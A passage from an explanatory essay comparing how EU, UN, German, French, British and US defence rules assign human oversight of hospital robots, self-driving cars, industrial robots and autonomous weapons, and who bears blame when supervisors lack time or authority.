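The change for machinery avoids two overlapping sets of rules, but the Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital could therefore receive a robot designed to be overseen without having any duty under the AI Act to give the robot's supervisor the authority or support to do the job. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to train people to use equipment, but that duty is vaguer.

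The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The software that detects people in the corridor clearly performs a safety function. Software that only finds the quickest route to the ward probably doesn't, even though a poor route could take the robot through a crowded waiting room.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be available to take over. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the system must handle all situations, including failures, while it is active. The driver can override it at any time. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in displays.

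The Regulation gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself, unless a severe failure forces it to stop sooner. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 280 metres in that time. Most drivers in the takeover studies would have responded within the 10 seconds, but the car would have begun to stop before the slowest did.

Besides requiring the driver to respond, this design gives them time to do so, removes a distraction and provides a fallback if they don't react. It still depends on the car detecting when it needs help.

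Driver assistance works differently. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the driver is still driving and has to watch constantly.

### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text covers countries such as the United States that don't use the same approval system. Each of those countries must still decide whether to bring it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

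The rules distinguish driving features that rely on a fallback user, a person who takes over when the car requests it, from features that don't need one. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, says the car must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control, and must stop safely if they don't respond. With either kind of feature, the car must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules while doing so, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a record from a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

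Few of the requirements are numerical. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes the duty that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe enough) and monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits cars that face too many situations for any list of tests to cover, but two approval authorities could accept different evidence that a person can take over.

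Remote assistance is the largest gap in the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the subjects that the first versions don't address. Governments couldn't agree on separate definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to use both terms for cases where the car needs help with a decision but keeps doing all the driving. The first UN rules will therefore contain little about the remote agents whom robotaxi companies already employ.

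### Reachable in Germany, absent in Britain

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every car with an autonomous driving function to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the function off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. When the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a way round the problem. The supervisor checks that the proposal is safe before approving it. They must also react to the car's fault signals and contact the passengers after a safety stop, but they don't have to watch the car between these events.

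German law gives the supervisor a job that a person can do. The car has usually stopped before the supervisor decides anything, so a slow answer is unlikely to cause a collision, though it can block a street. The car must also reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

A separate ordinance covers remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial and lets a person at a control station steer a car on public roads in an approved area. That person counts as the driver and has to watch constantly. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), distinguish a remote operator from a driver. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes their definition of a remote operator, who "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle". Tesla's last-resort remote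 driving in the United States would not fit that definition.

In France, remote operators also need official authorisation and a licence for the type of vehicle, and a separate supervisor verifies that they follow the procedures, according to another note from DGITM (2024).

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Some cars will need a "user-in-charge", who sits in a position to drive and responds to requests to take over. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, describes this person as able to step in within a time that suits the other activities they are allowed to do. Other cars will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

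While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. This immunity ends if they ignore a request to take over and the time for doing so runs out. The car must give a signal they can perceive and enough time to prepare, and it must be able to deal safely with their failure to respond. These conditions tie the person's liability to an actual opportunity to act. The main scheme is not due to start until the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how much time courts will consider enough.

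### Letting go as a way to stop

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It is voluntary, but manufacturers often follow such standards to show that they comply with the law. The standard doesn't require anyone to watch a robot running in automatic mode. Instead, guards keep people out, or sensors slow or stop the robot when someone comes close.

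Manual mode is for teaching the robot or testing a program, when a person may have to stand inside the guarded area. At reduced speed, the tool may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the person has to hold an enabling device, usually a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. It stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. If they take a second to react, the tool can travel 25 centimetres before the stop begins.

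The standard also distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers automatically. Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other protection and must work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop button may allow the machine to be restarted but must not restart it.

An enabling device is an unusually good way to ensure that a person can intervene, because stopping the robot takes no understanding and almost no time. It works for a person beside one slow robot arm, but a remote supervisor of ten robots can't hold ten of these devices, and a robot carrying a load may need to do something other than stop.

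The 2025 edition also includes requirements, previously published in a separate document, for robots that share a workspace with people. It treats collaboration as a feature of the application, not of the robot, since the same arm can be safe when handing over cardboard boxes but unsafe when handing over knives.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the term "meaningful human control", and American officials have argued that judgement about using force is different from manual control of a weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without approving each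 target.

The Directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the weapon's display and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input. Developers must test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. Some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt from that review.

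These conditions address the planners and developers whom Trabucco thought the debate neglects. But the Directive sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so it doesn't rule out in advance a weapon that fires when its operator fails to answer, as Trabucco's imagined drone did. Reviewers could reject that drone because such a strike would go against the planner's intentions, but only if they noticed, before anyone used it, what it does when nobody replies.

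### Can a supervisor take the blame without having control?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, protecting the company and its technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Critics fear that laws requiring a human supervisor will put more people in this position. The company decides how many robots a supervisor watches, what the display shows and how long the supervisor has to respond, but after an accident the supervisor is the easiest person to identify.

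The Tempe crash partly fits this description, since prosecutors charged the supervisor but not Uber. The newer laws would not necessarily have changed that. Under the British definition, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is watching it in order to intervene. A test supervisor, who has the hardest job, would therefore not get the immunity given to a user-in-charge, whom the law has already relieved of watching.

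IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker named Walter, who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". An online essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far in arguing that Article 14 relies on oversight with no evidence that it works, since people do catch some failures, particularly when they have time and have seen a failure before. The criticism is more convincing about the clause requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, because many Tesla drivers became complacent even though Tesla had told them not to.

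Some laws move the cost of accidents away from the supervisor. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable to victims even when not at fault, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. In Texas, the automated system itself counts as the operator while it is engaged, and traffic citations generally go to the owner or the company with the permit, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer owes a victim no less because someone else, such as a supervisor, also made a mistake.

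Compensation and criminal guilt are separate, however. A supervisor whose employer's insurer pays the victim may still face prosecution.

### Training, logs and workload

Regulators can answer that they require organisations to train supervisors as well as name them, to keep records, and to design the work so that supervisors can do their job.

Training is the most familiar of these duties, but it can't give a supervisor more time, and the EU has weakened the requirement. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because lawmakers judged the old duty too heavy for small firms. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, but not for the hospital's robots, which are machinery.

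Logs could show whether a supervisor had a fair chance to act. For machines that learn, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to record the safety software's decisions and keep the data for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years. But both records are "exclusively" for showing an authority that the machine complies with the rules. A supervisor accused of carelessness has no right to them under these provisions and would have to obtain them through a court or another law.

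Workload gets the least attention. The Machinery Regulation's section on ergonomics requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. But it binds the manufacturer, not the hospital, which could later double the number of robots per supervisor. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor Article 14 requires anyone to stage a failure and check whether the supervisor catches it.

Regulation 157 and the British Act best satisfy the ordering responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability for the person in the car, because both connect the duty to respond with time to respond and a fallback. The EU's rules for machinery secure the authority to stop a robot and much of the information needed, but they leave the supervisor's ability largely to the employer. The hospital could close part of that gap by logging when each alert arrived, what the supervisor could see and how many other robots were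 waiting. If nine alerts were open when a robot struck a patient, investigators should start with the person who set the staffing level.
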